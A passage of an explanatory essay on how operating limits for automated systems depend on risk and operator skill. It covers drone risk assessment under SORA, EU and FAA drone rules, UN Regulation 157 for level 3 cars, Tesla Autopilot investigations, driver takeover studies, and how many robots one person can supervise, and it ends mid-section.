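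| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA | outside SORA | outside SORA |

Controlled ground is an area the operator keeps clear of outsiders. Below that row, each band allows ten times as many people as the one above and adds one point, so a point represents roughly a tenfold rise in risk. The columns use the maximum speed the drone's designer allows, so an operator who promises to fly slowly stays in the same column.

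Operators can subtract points for safety measures, such as flying when fewer people are about, fitting a parachute, or showing that most people below are indoors and that the drone would not break through a roof. A measure generally has to cut the risk by about 90 percent to subtract one point. If the final class is still above 7, the operation moves to the certified category.

Population density is a narrow measure of environmental complexity. Wind, terrain, power lines and radio interference are all on the ALFUS group's list, but they do not affect the ground risk class. A crash in a suburb is more likely to hit someone than a crash in a field, even if the suburb is no harder to fly over. SORA deals with weather separately, by requiring operators to define the conditions in which they will fly and, at higher levels, requiring designers to build for those conditions.

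The density figures can also be wrong. EASA warns that maps based on census data typically show commercial, industrial and recreational areas as unpopulated, although these areas may be crowded for part of the day. Authorities can require operators to use maps that flag such places and correct the figures.

### Adding the air

Air risk has four classes, from a to d, according to how often a drone would meet a crewed aircraft. Class a covers places such as reserved airspace or parts of northern Sweden, where meetings are so rare that the drone needs no means of detecting traffic. The chance of a meeting is low but not negligible in class b, moderate in class c, and high in class d.

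A drone flying out of sight in class b needs equipment that helps its pilot detect other aircraft. Below 500 feet, JARUS expects the drone to avoid them mostly by descending quickly to a height crewed aircraft do not use.

The ground and air risk classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. JARUS presents this as a grid, which amounts to taking the higher of two minimums. Air risk classes a, b, c and d require at least SAIL I, II, IV and VI. Ground risk classes 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 require at least SAIL II, III, IV, V and VI. A drone over an empty field in class d airspace is therefore at SAIL VI, however few people are below. Unlike an ALFUS average, the grid does not let a low score offset a high one.

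The SAIL limits how often an operation may go out of control. The test hours in EASA's guidance on test flying imply a maximum rate for each level, which the guidance does not state. A designer can support some safety claims with at least 30 hours of failure-free test flights for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. Those hours give 95 percent confidence that the drone loses control less than about once in 10, 100 and 1,000 hours, respectively. If the pattern continues, SAIL V allows one loss of control in 100,000 hours. Proving that by test flying would take 300,000 hours, and EASA considers the method infeasible at that level.

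### One drone over different ground

One example is a three-metre drone with a top speed of 35 metres per second (126 km/h), flying in air risk class b with no measures to reduce the risk. The SAIL sets how strictly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives, including objective 9 on crew training and objective 18 on automatic protection from the pilot's errors.

| People per square km | Ground risk class | SAIL | Crew training (objective 9) | Protection from pilot error (objective 18) |
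|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground | 1 | II | low | not required |
| Under 5 | 3 | II | low | not required |
| Under 50 | 4 | III | medium | low |
| Under 500 | 5 | IV | medium | medium |
| Under 5,000 | 6 | V | high | high |
| Under 50,000 | 7 | VI | high | high |
| Over 50,000 | 8 | certified category | – | – |

Over a fenced-off quarry, the drone is in ground risk class 1. That would allow SAIL I, but the airspace raises it to SAIL II. The operator has to meet the training objective only at the low level and does not have to show any automatic protection from pilot error. Over scattered houses on large plots, with up to 500 people per square kilometre, the same drone is at SAIL IV, and the objectives for training and error protection are both at medium. In a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, it is at SAIL V and both objectives are at high.

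The step from SAIL IV to SAIL V is the largest in this example. JARUS's table sets no objectives at the high level for SAIL II, four for SAIL IV and 14 for SAIL V. Some commenters on EASA's safety objectives for drone designs complained that requirements rose too steeply at this step. EASA answered that operations at SAIL V and VI carry higher risks and need stricter objectives.

### What each training level demands

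Crews study the same basic subjects at every level, whether they fly over a suburb or a quarry. Annex E of EASA's guidance lists these as drone regulations, airspace, airmanship, human limitations, weather, navigation, the drone itself, operating procedures and any outside services the crew relies on. At every level, the training must also enable the crew to handle normal, abnormal and emergency situations, and the operator must specify how proficient the crew has to be and how often it retrains.

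The levels differ in how much proof the operator has to provide:

- **Low (SAIL I and II):** the operator declares that the crew is trained and keeps evidence available.
- **Medium (SAIL III and IV):** the operator also keeps an up-to-date syllabus and has evidence of both theoretical and practical training.
- **High (SAIL V and VI):** the national authority, or a body it designates, approves the syllabus and verifies the crew's competence.

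A good crew may therefore move from the low level to the high one without learning anything new. The authority accepts the operator's word where a crash would probably hit nobody, but requires someone independent to examine the crew for flights over a suburb. This is a sensible use of inspectors' time, since checking skill takes a lot of it. Training for a suburb will still often be harder, because it has to suit the operation and there are fewer safe places to land.

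Other crew objectives do become more demanding in substance. At the low level, an operator needs a policy under which crew members declare themselves fit to fly. The medium level adds set duty and rest times, and the high level adds medical fitness and a system for managing fatigue. Crews also need teamwork training at the medium level and a spare communication device at the high level.

Objective 18 makes the drone less dependent on the pilot's skill. Every drone has a flight envelope, the range of speeds and loads it can safely withstand. At the objective's low level, the flight controls must prevent any single pilot input from taking the drone outside that envelope in normal conditions. At the medium and high levels, they must keep the drone inside it despite several pilot errors, including during emergencies. For SAIL IV, EASA must have verified the design, and for SAIL V and VI the drone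 needs a type certificate, the kind of approval airliners have.

Flying over denser populations therefore requires a more thoroughly checked crew and a drone that tolerates more mistakes. Requiring both makes sense if even a well-trained pilot will sometimes make a serious error. If the operator shows that the pilot is not in the control loop, objective 18 no longer applies, but objective 9 still does.

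### Why a better pilot does not lower the risk class

Under the captain's hundred-hour rule, pilots gain wider operating limits with experience. SORA instead bases the required level of training on the surroundings, and having exceptional rather than average pilots does not change an operator's ground risk class.

The ground risk class estimates how much harm follows a loss of control, which JARUS defines as a situation that contingency procedures could not handle, or whose outcome "highly relies on providence". The pilot can do little at that point, so skill matters earlier, when it can prevent trouble from becoming a loss of control.

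In the first section's model, h(1 − p) is the rate of unresolved situations. For a drone, the expected number of deaths per hour is roughly

h(1 − p) × deaths per loss of control

Higher population density raises the last term, so h(1 − p), the rate of losing control, has to fall to keep the total within the target. In a suburb with ten times as many people, the operation can lose control only a tenth as often. A better pilot raises p but does not change how many people are below.

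SORA generally does not let an operator compensate for a less reliable drone with a better crew, even if h(1 − p) would stay low enough. Each objective has its own required level, so an operator at SAIL V cannot offer outstanding pilots in place of a type-certified drone. This will sometimes restrict a very capable crew with a simple drone. It is still reasonable, because an authority can inspect a design before the first flight but cannot easily measure skill.

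### Observers and a clean record

SORA lets the operator subtract one point from the ground risk class if crew members watch the ground so that the drone can avoid people. For the three-metre drone over the suburb, that lowers the class from 6 to 5 and the SAIL from V to IV. This can save the operator a lot of money, because the crew training requirement drops from high to medium and, under the EU version, the drone no longer needs a type certificate.

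Keeping the drone in sight, or posting an observer who watches the sky, lowers the air risk by one class, though never to class a. The example in class b is therefore unaffected, but a flight over controlled ground in class c would drop from SAIL IV to SAIL II.

An operator gets the credit for having an observer in position, regardless of how well that person watches. But EASA assumes that an observer cannot detect aircraft more than two nautical miles away, and it wants warnings to reach the pilot in under 15 seconds. A light aircraft at 100 knots covers two nautical miles in 72 seconds, so a 15-second delay would use up about a fifth of that time.

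Authorities can also widen the limits for an operator with a record of safe flights. In an example from EASA, an operator at SAIL II may fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the authority could allow flights at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000, provided everything else stays the same and the operator shows that it has dealt with any new hazards in the denser area.

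These hours directly test h(1 − p) for the drone, procedures and crew together, so good pilots help to earn the higher limit even though nobody scores them individually. Authorities may also let operators pool their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent. A fleet of ten drones flying six hours a day would reach 3,000 hours in 50 days. Those hours are good evidence only if the early flights are representative, since flights made only in calm summer weather show little about performance in winter.

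### When the drone leaves its area

If a drone strays into the contingency volume, the crew tries to bring it back. If it leaves that volume, the crew or an automatic system must end the flight immediately so that the drone comes down in the ground risk buffer. For many drones, coming down there is a usable minimal risk condition, because nobody is on board and the buffer counts towards the density score.

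Some drones will fly on regardless, so operators must also consider the neighbouring area. It extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For the three-metre drone, the distance is 6.3 kilometres.

Suppose the quarry lies next to a suburb, and the area within 6.3 kilometres averages 3,000 people per square kilometre. The flight over the quarry is only SAIL II, so the drone may be fairly unreliable. If the operator does not assume that roofs will protect people, JARUS requires medium containment. Under EASA's version, this means that no single failure may carry the drone beyond the buffer. A separate system for ending the flight could ensure this. A drone approved for SAIL V would need only low containment in the same place, because it should lose control far less often.

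### The open category: an exam that brings the pilot closer

The EU's rules for small drones set wider operating limits for more skilled pilots. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947 defines the open category, in which pilots keep the drone in sight and generally no higher than 120 metres. If a drone weighs under 4 kilograms and carries the EU's C2 class label, a pilot who has passed only the basic online exam must keep it at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

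With a further certificate, the same pilot can fly the same drone as close as 30 metres to people who are not involved in the flight, or 5 metres in its low-speed mode. To get the certificate, the pilot practises alone in an area away from people, declares the practice complete, and passes a theory exam of at least 30 multiple-choice questions. The exam covers weather, the drone's flight performance and how to reduce the risk to people on the ground.

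Because no examiner has to watch the pilot fly, the exam is a weak measure of handling skill, arguably weaker than an airline captain's flight hours. The rules compensate by limiting the drone's weight and speed, and pilots with the certificate still may not fly over uninvolved people.

Open-category pilots choose where to fly without asking for approval. The regulator cannot review the location beforehand, so it has to set limits on the pilot and the drone. These pilots also usually steer by hand and can see who is nearby, so their judgement has more influence on the outcome. In the specific category, the authority can review the area, the drone and the crew together before the first flight.

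### The FAA's plan to drop the pilot certificate

The United States may take a third approach. Its current rules for small commercial drones, Part 107, require a certificated remote pilot, and the drone must stay in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108, which would make flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) routine. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the proposal as replacing a patchwork of waivers and exemptions with one set of rules for uses such as delivery, farming and inspection.

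According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the rule would also set limits by population density, with five categories and tighter restrictions as more people live below the route. It would ban flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts and sports events. Lower-risk operators would need a permit, while those with larger, heavier or faster drones, or bigger fleets, would need a certificate with stricter conditions. The company would hold the permit or certificate.

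No individual would need a pilot certificate at any population density. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of all the company's flights, and a flight coordinator would oversee flights as they happen and step in when necessary. *Flying* reports that the FAA would evaluate case by case any proposal for one person to fly several drones at once.

The FAA reasons that these drones will largely fly themselves. Staff would give simple commands instead of steering, so they would have little use for a traditional pilot's skills. The agency also wants to hold the company responsible for safety, including staff training, whereas existing rules place much of that duty on the pilot.

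This is a good argument against testing manual flying, but the Part 107 certificate does not test it. Applicants take a written exam on subjects such as airspace, weather and regulations, and a flight coordinator may need that knowledge to recognise when a flight should not continue. In Casner's simulator study, airline pilots also had more trouble thinking about the flight than hand-flying.

The company could teach the same subjects, and could teach them better for its own drones and routes, but who would check the training is an open question. Under SORA, the operator's own declaration about training is enough at SAIL I and II, but an outside party must check the crew at SAIL V. If a rule doesn't require individual certificates, inspections of the company have to provide comparable assurance.

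### Objections and delay

Groups representing crewed aircraft have concentrated on another part of the proposal, which would in certain circumstances give drones right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically. Crop-spraying pilots fly very low, and the National Agricultural Aviation Association warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger" low-flying crewed aircraft.

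The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) asked the FAA to keep the existing right-of-way rules, which are based on how well each aircraft can manoeuvre. It also wanted drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position, and called for a revised proposal before any final rule.

The dispute also concerns whose skill the system relies on. If a drone has right of way, avoiding a collision depends partly on the pilot of a crewed aircraft, who is not involved in the drone operation and may struggle to see something so small. SORA leaves the task with the drone's operator and requires better detection equipment where crewed aircraft are more common. AOPA's position is stronger on safety, but drone companies would have to pay for sensors that can detect aircraft that transmit nothing.

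In January 2026 the FAA reopened *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* for further comments on right of way and electronic broadcasting. The White House's regulatory review office has had the final rule since 10 July 2026. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December, as Ryan (2026) reported the next day in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

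The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, which represents the drone industry, responded by urging the government to publish the rule. It wants requirements proportionate to risk and a clear route for companies that already fly under waivers. Until a final rule takes effect, small commercial drones that fly out of sight under Part 107 need a waiver and a certificated pilot.

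## Cars that hand back to the driver

Airlines and drone operators select, train and check the people who take over from their automated systems. Carmakers sell to the public, so the driver who has to take over from a partly automated car may be 18 or 80, may be exhausted, and may never have read the manual.

This ordinary driver is the fallback at both level 2 and level 3. A level 2 driver has to supervise constantly and notice when something is wrong, while a level 3 driver has to take over when the software detects a problem and requests it.

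This limits how much a good driver can improve safety at level 3. Suppose a car meets a situation it cannot handle once in 1,000 hours. It recognises 99 percent of these situations and calls the driver, who takes over in time nine times out of ten. If the driver fails to respond, the car stops, and one in 20 of those stops ends in harm. The recognised situations then cause harm about once in 200,000 hours. If every unrecognised situation ends in harm, because nobody is watching the road, those cause harm once in 100,000 hours. A driver who always took over in time would prevent only the harm from recognised situations, which is about a third of the total.

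### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for level 3 cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without input from the driver. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties to it.

A driver may activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. In practice, these are mostly motorways. The restriction removes oncoming cars, crossing traffic and most people on foot, which are among the hardest things for a car to deal with.

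The first version also capped the speed at 60 km/h, which made the system useful mainly in traffic jams. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it in June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). Minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs record that the Swiss expert called the increase counterproductive because Switzerland was revising its traffic rules around 60 km/h, and that experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals either.

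A carmaker that wants its automated system to operate above 60 km/h has to build a car that can change lanes during an emergency stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. The condition is sensible because a stationary car in a live lane is in far more danger when the traffic behind it is travelling at 130 km/h. Under the regulation, carmakers can widen the operating limits by improving the car's own fallback, and the requirements on the driver are no stricter at the higher speed.

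The limit also changes during a trip. The system must continually work out the highest speed at which it can operate, up to a maximum of 130 km/h, given the weather, the road and the state of its sensors.

### Ten seconds to respond

When the car approaches a limit, it issues a takeover request, and the regulation sets the timing:

| Time after the request starts | What the car must do |
|---|---|
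| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal, add a sound or vibration, and stop any film or game on its own screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and include a physical one, such as a vibrating seat or a jolt of the brakes |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin to stop by itself if the driver has not responded |

The car keeps driving during these ten seconds, covering about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 at 130 km/h. It then brakes, normally no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and switches on its hazard lights. Stopping from 130 km/h takes another 160 metres or so, for a total of roughly half a kilometre.

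The car has to pick the safest stopping place it can reach. If it cannot change lanes, it stops in its own lane. Once it has stopped, it may not move off without input from the driver. The driver can't use the system again until the engine has been restarted.

For an event known in advance, such as reaching its motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough that it can stop before getting there if the driver never responds. If roadworks, heavy rain, missing lane markings or a load falling off a lorry give less notice, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself. It may not switch off and leave the driver to deal with the crash. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately instead of waiting ten seconds.

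The regulation requires the car to check whether the driver is available to take over. If the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must issue a takeover request. The car also monitors signs of availability such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

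None of these checks measures skill. A driver who passed their driving test last week gets the same speed limit and the same ten seconds to take over as one with 30 years of motorway driving.

### The few level 3 cars on sale

Very few people have been able to buy a level 3 car. Honda leased about 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, on the S-Class and the electric EQS, and later offered it in California and Nevada at up to 40 mph. BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series that works at up to 60 km/h.

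In early 2025 Mercedes raised Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h, still well below the regulation's cap. At that speed the car had to be in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. In January 2026 German media reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class because demand was low and the system was expensive. Mercedes focused on a more capable level 2 system, which works on far more roads but needs the driver's constant attention.

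China approved its first two level 3 models in December 2025. Changan's car could drive itself in jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox model at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Designated fleet companies ran both, so private buyers could not yet get them.

### China's wider definition of the limits

An operational design domain (ODD) covers only external conditions. In *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that this is too narrow because a car's ability to drive itself safely also depends on its own condition. They proposed a broader term, the operational design condition (ODC).

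China's standards bodies adopted the term in GB/T 45312-2025, *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), which took effect on 28 February 2025. The standard is recommended, so compliance is voluntary unless another rule requires it. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide on NewlyPossible.org, summarises the ODC as the operational design domain plus the state of the vehicle, driver and passengers, and any other necessary conditions.

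Carmakers must state whether each listed element is "allowed" or "not allowed". For many elements they also give a range, such as the pothole depth or lane width the system can handle. The system must be able to identify every declared element continuously. If it encounters one that is not allowed, it must either stay off or, if already active, end automated driving in a controlled way. A carmaker therefore cannot exclude black ice, for example, unless the car can detect it.

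OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, an independent project that has transcribed the standard, counts 144 elements in seven categories. Five categories describe the surroundings, including details such as ruts, fallen leaves and the colour of the lane markings. The other two cover the people in the car and the car itself. According to Sina Auto's *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？* (2026), the driver items include attention, posture and seat-belt use, and the vehicle items include speed, acceleration and the condition of the car's sensors and maps.

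Much of this resembles the UN regulation, which also requires a fastened belt, an available driver and a successful self-check before the driver can switch the system on. The Chinese standard's main contribution is to put all the conditions in one declaration that outsiders can compare. According to OpenODC, carmakers currently describe their systems' limits in incompatible formats, and buyers often discover those limits only after an incident.

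The standard covers the driver's state, which can change from one minute to the next, but not the driver's skill. China's next rules come a little closer to addressing skill. A mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 cars takes effect there on 1 July 2027 (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). According to the NewlyPossible.org guide, the Chinese standard requires user training and monitoring of the driver's ability to take over. A draft revision of the traffic law would also require manufacturers and importers to train owners, and would make them responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated system was driving. That responsibility would give them a good reason not to declare wider limits than the car can handle.

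### Tesla and the 2016 Williston crash

At level 2, the argument has been about whether the car should enforce any limits. Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. On 7 May 2016, a Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot hit the trailer of a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car did not brake, and its driver was killed.

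The fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida happened on a divided highway with occasional junctions, a type of road on which Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot. The software still allowed automatic steering there at up to 90 mph, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said the system had "worked as designed" but gave the driver far too much leeway to stop paying attention.

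The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The board called on Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards that limit driver assistance to the conditions it was designed for. It warned that the risk of misuse remains unless systems restrict their own operation in this way, in a finding quoted in ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*.

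The NTSB can only make recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, had already closed its own investigation of 43,781 Teslas in January 2017 without finding a defect. It noted that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash. NHTSA saw this as pointing to the driver's inattention, since an attentive person would have had time to brake, but the NTSB thought the car's design was partly responsible for that inattention.

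In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla told the NTSB that operational design domain limits do not apply to level 2 systems, because the driver decides where the system is suitable. In October 2021, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company had still not formally responded to the 2017 recommendation.

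Tesla's argument has some merit. The driver is legally in charge, can see things that a map does not show, and may be safer with the assistance than without it on a road that the manual excludes. But the argument assumes that drivers know the system's limits, and the way the Williston driver used the system before the crash suggested to the NTSB that this driver did not. Carmakers could also enforce a limit. From 2017, General Motors' Super Cruise worked only on divided highways that the company had mapped.

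The NTSB's recommendation to confine a system to the conditions it was designed for also has a weakness, because the manufacturer chooses those conditions. Tesla later developed Full Self-Driving (FSD), a level 2 system intended for city streets as well as motorways. If a system is designed for nearly every road, the recommendation restricts its use very little.

### The 2023 recall and later investigations

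In 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas on Autopilot that had hit parked emergency vehicles. It led to a recall in December 2023 of about two million cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States. According to the recall notice, Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out a software update that added more noticeable warnings, extra checks when drivers used automatic steering away from motorways, and a suspension for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not block automatic steering on unsuitable roads.

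NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for a product they could use so widely. It then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued and owners could reverse part of the update.

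In October 2024 the agency began investigating FSD in about 2.4 million cars after four collisions in poor visibility. A year later it opened a second investigation, covering 2.88 million cars, over traffic violations such as running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reported that the second investigation began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

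California's Department of Motor Vehicles focused on Tesla's marketing. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that names such as "Autopilot" had misled buyers. Two months later, after Tesla changed its marketing, the department dropped its threat to suspend the company's licences.

Fatal crashes have continued to appear in federal records. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, described a New Jersey crash in which a Tesla crossed the median and killed a man. The following month, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more cases in federal filings. Such reports do not establish that the software caused a crash, because manufacturers must report any serious crash in which driver assistance was on within the previous 30 seconds, and Tesla withholds many details from the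 public versions. Without comparable mileage figures, the reports also do not show whether assisted driving is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving.

Tesla has begun to vary how much supervision it demands. In December 2025 Musk wrote that the newest version of FSD would let drivers send text messages, depending on the "context of surrounding traffic". Most US states ban texting at the wheel. Asking for less attention in easy surroundings is defensible in principle, but it suits level 3 better, where the car must detect when it is reaching its limits and give the driver time to take over. At level 2 the driver may get no warning, and traffic can appear suddenly on an empty road.

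### Did Tesla's Safety Score measure skill?

For about a year, Tesla tried to match its software to the driver. In September 2021 it introduced a Safety Score from 0 to 100 for owners who wanted to join the public test of FSD. The first 1,000 or so people it admitted needed a perfect score over at least 100 miles. Tesla lowered the threshold in steps to 80 and dropped the requirement in November 2022, when it opened the test to every North American owner who had paid for FSD.

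The score came from a formula that predicted collisions per million miles. With Tesla's coefficients rounded, it was

collisions = 0.683 × 1.014^W × 1.127^B × 1.020^T × 1.0014^F × 1.317^D

score = 115.4 − 22.5 × collisions

W is the number of forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles. B and T are the percentages of braking and turning that were harsh, and F is the percentage of time spent following too closely. D is 1 if Autopilot shut itself off because the driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, and 0 otherwise. A driver with zeros for all five variables scored 100. One forced shut-off lowered that to about 95, and an extra percentage point of harsh braking lowered the score by about two points.

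Only factor D related to supervision. The other four measured how the owner drove by hand, so someone who had never used Autopilot could score 100 and receive experimental software that needed close supervision. Factor D identified only drivers who had ignored several warnings, and could not distinguish a driver who spotted the car's mistakes early from one who held the wheel and daydreamed.

The score estimated how often the owner would crash when driving manually, but Tesla needed an estimate of the chance that the owner would catch the software's error in time, which is p in the model of harm as h(1 − p). Cautious drivers may also be cautious supervisors, but Tesla never published evidence that high scorers intervened sooner or more reliably.

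Early versions of FSD failed often, so Tesla could have used a better measure by recording how quickly and smoothly each driver corrected errors. If a driver had to step in once every ten miles, demonstrating a p of 0.99 would take about 300 faultless interventions over 3,000 miles, or a few months of driving. Tesla did suspend testers who repeatedly ignored the attention warnings, which was closer to a test of supervision than the score used to admit them.

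### What affects a takeover

Researchers have studied takeovers mostly in driving simulators. A typical participant reads or plays a game while the simulated car drives on a motorway. The car then issues a takeover request, often because a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Measures of takeover quality include how close the driver comes to a collision and how harshly they brake.

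In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of a little under three seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or tablet, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily take over well, though. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning. Those with five seconds acted sooner but generally did worse. Regaining an understanding of the road takes longer than grabbing the wheel. In *Minimum Time to Situation Awareness in Scenarios Involving Transfer of Control from an Automated Driving Suite* (2016), Samuel and colleagues found that drivers needed at least eight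 seconds to become as aware of hidden hazards as people who had been driving all along. The UN regulation's ten seconds is only slightly longer.

Drivers' takeover times also vary widely when they aren't rushed. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to resume control at 70 mph in their own time. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. Under the UN regulation, a car could have begun to stop long before the slowest driver responded.

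**Traffic density.** In *Taking Over Control From Highly Automated Vehicles in Complex Traffic Situations* (2016), Gold and colleagues tested 72 drivers in traffic of 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. When other traffic was present, drivers took longer to take over, came closer to hitting something and crashed more often. Half of the drivers also played a spoken guessing game, which did not affect takeover time and had only minor effects on takeover quality.

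Evidence is mixed on whether driving experience helps people take back control. Wright and colleagues (2016) found that experienced drivers regained awareness of the road faster than inexperienced ones. But in *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control in highly automated driving* (2016), Körber and colleagues compared 36 drivers aged 28 or under with 36 aged 60 or over, who would generally have had decades more practice. The older group responded about as quickly and coped about as well. They braked more often and harder, and kept a larger margin from a collision. Age is an imperfect proxy for experience, because slower reflexes may offset some of the benefit of practice.

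*Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust* (Hergeth et al., 2017) compared drivers who had no introduction to takeover requests with drivers who had read a description, experienced a request, or both. The preparation helped mainly in the first takeover and much less in the second, by which time everyone had some experience. Worryingly, drivers with no preparation also trusted the system most.

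### Should different drivers get different limits?

Gold, Happee and Bengler provide the best comparison of these factors in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018). They built statistical models from 753 simulated takeovers and checked them against another 729, mostly from other research groups. The time available, the traffic density and the number of previous takeovers had strong effects on performance. The driver's age, the lane and the activity that the takeover interrupted explained little of the variation.

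This is a reasonable case for limits that depend on traffic. A car can count the vehicles around it, and in dense traffic it could slow down or call the driver earlier. The UN regulation already requires the car to adapt its speed to the weather and the road, but it sets the same ten-second minimum for empty and crowded motorways.

The case for permanently different limits for different drivers is much weaker. A rule based on age or years of driving would restrict many people who take over well and admit many who do not. Experience of takeovers is a better criterion, and everyone could get it before using the system. A carmaker could require one or two practice takeovers on a simulator or a quiet road, and again after a long gap. The experiments do not show how long the benefit of practice lasts, because participants usually got their second takeover request within an hour, whereas an owner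 might wait months.

All of these results also come from people who knew they were in an experiment and that a simulated crash could not hurt them. Real drivers may be slower to take over after weeks without a request, or more careful because their lives are at stake.

It would also be hard to base a personal limit on a driver's own record, because the same driver can need three seconds to take over on one day and 15 on another, depending on sleep, mood and what they are holding. For level 3, what the driver is doing now is probably a better basis for a limit than their past driving. A car that detects a drowsy driver could slow down or ask the driver to take over while the road is still easy.

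## One person supervising many robots: the experiments

Companies that run drones, search robots or driverless taxis want one person to supervise several machines, because otherwise the automation saves little labour. The number of machines per person then becomes one of the system's operating limits, and researchers have spent more than twenty years testing how high it can be.

### Neglect time and interaction time

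The usual estimate compares a robot's neglect time (NT), the period it can work unattended, with its interaction time (IT), the time a person then needs to bring its performance back to an acceptable level. Entering commands takes only part of the interaction time. According to Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004), the operator also has to choose which robot to help, recall what it was doing and work out a solution.

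Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), gave the name fan-out to the number of robots a person can run at once. While one robot works alone for NT seconds, the operator has time for NT/IT visits to other robots. Counting the original robot as well,

robots per person = NT/IT + 1

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) treat the result as an upper bound that applies only to identical robots working independently of one another.

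If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, one operator can run 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots. In more cluttered surroundings, where each robot can work alone for only 20 seconds, the result falls to 2.3, so the operator can run only two. A more skilled operator who needs 10 seconds per visit can run three robots there. Running five would require finishing each visit in 5 seconds.

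In the example, each robot takes 15 of every 75 seconds, so five robots fill all of the operator's time, and the operator can keep up only if no two ever need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. This operator is busy 60 percent of the time with three robots and 80 percent with four.

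### The cost of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding waiting time (WT), during which a robot needs help but nobody is giving it:

robots per person = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. An average wait of 15 seconds changes the example considerably:

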